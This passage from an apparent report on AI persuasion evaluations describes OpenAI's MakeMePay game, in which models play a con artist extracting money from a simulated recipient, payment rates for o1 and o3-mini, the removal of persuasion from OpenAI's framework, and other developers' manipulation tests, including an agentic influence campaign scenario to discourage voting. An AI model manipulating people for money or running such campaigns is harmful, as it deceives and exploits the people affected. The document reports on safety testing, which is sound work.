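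The company also used simulated listeners. In a game called MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The released version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations but obtained only 4% of the available money. A version of o3-mini without safety training got a payment in 79% of conversations but obtained only 9% of the money. Adding safety measures to o1 raised the share of conversations with a payment by 3 percentage points but lowered the share of money obtained by 1 percentage point, so the direction of the change depends on whether success is measured by how often the model gets paid or by how much money it gets.

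In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list of dangerous capabilities that the company tracks to three areas, none of which is persuasion. A commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to dropping persuasion entirely. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers subjects such as cybersecurity, alignment and monitoring, but doesn't mention persuasion.

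Other developers still test for related risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out influence operations on its own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes the first version of this test, in which the model works on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. One scenario is a campaign to discourage people from voting. The test measures whether a model can organise a campaign, which is a different ability from changing readers' minds.

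Google DeepMind still uses human participants. It describes its manipulation evaluations, which include the human studies discussed earlier, as the foundation for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026).
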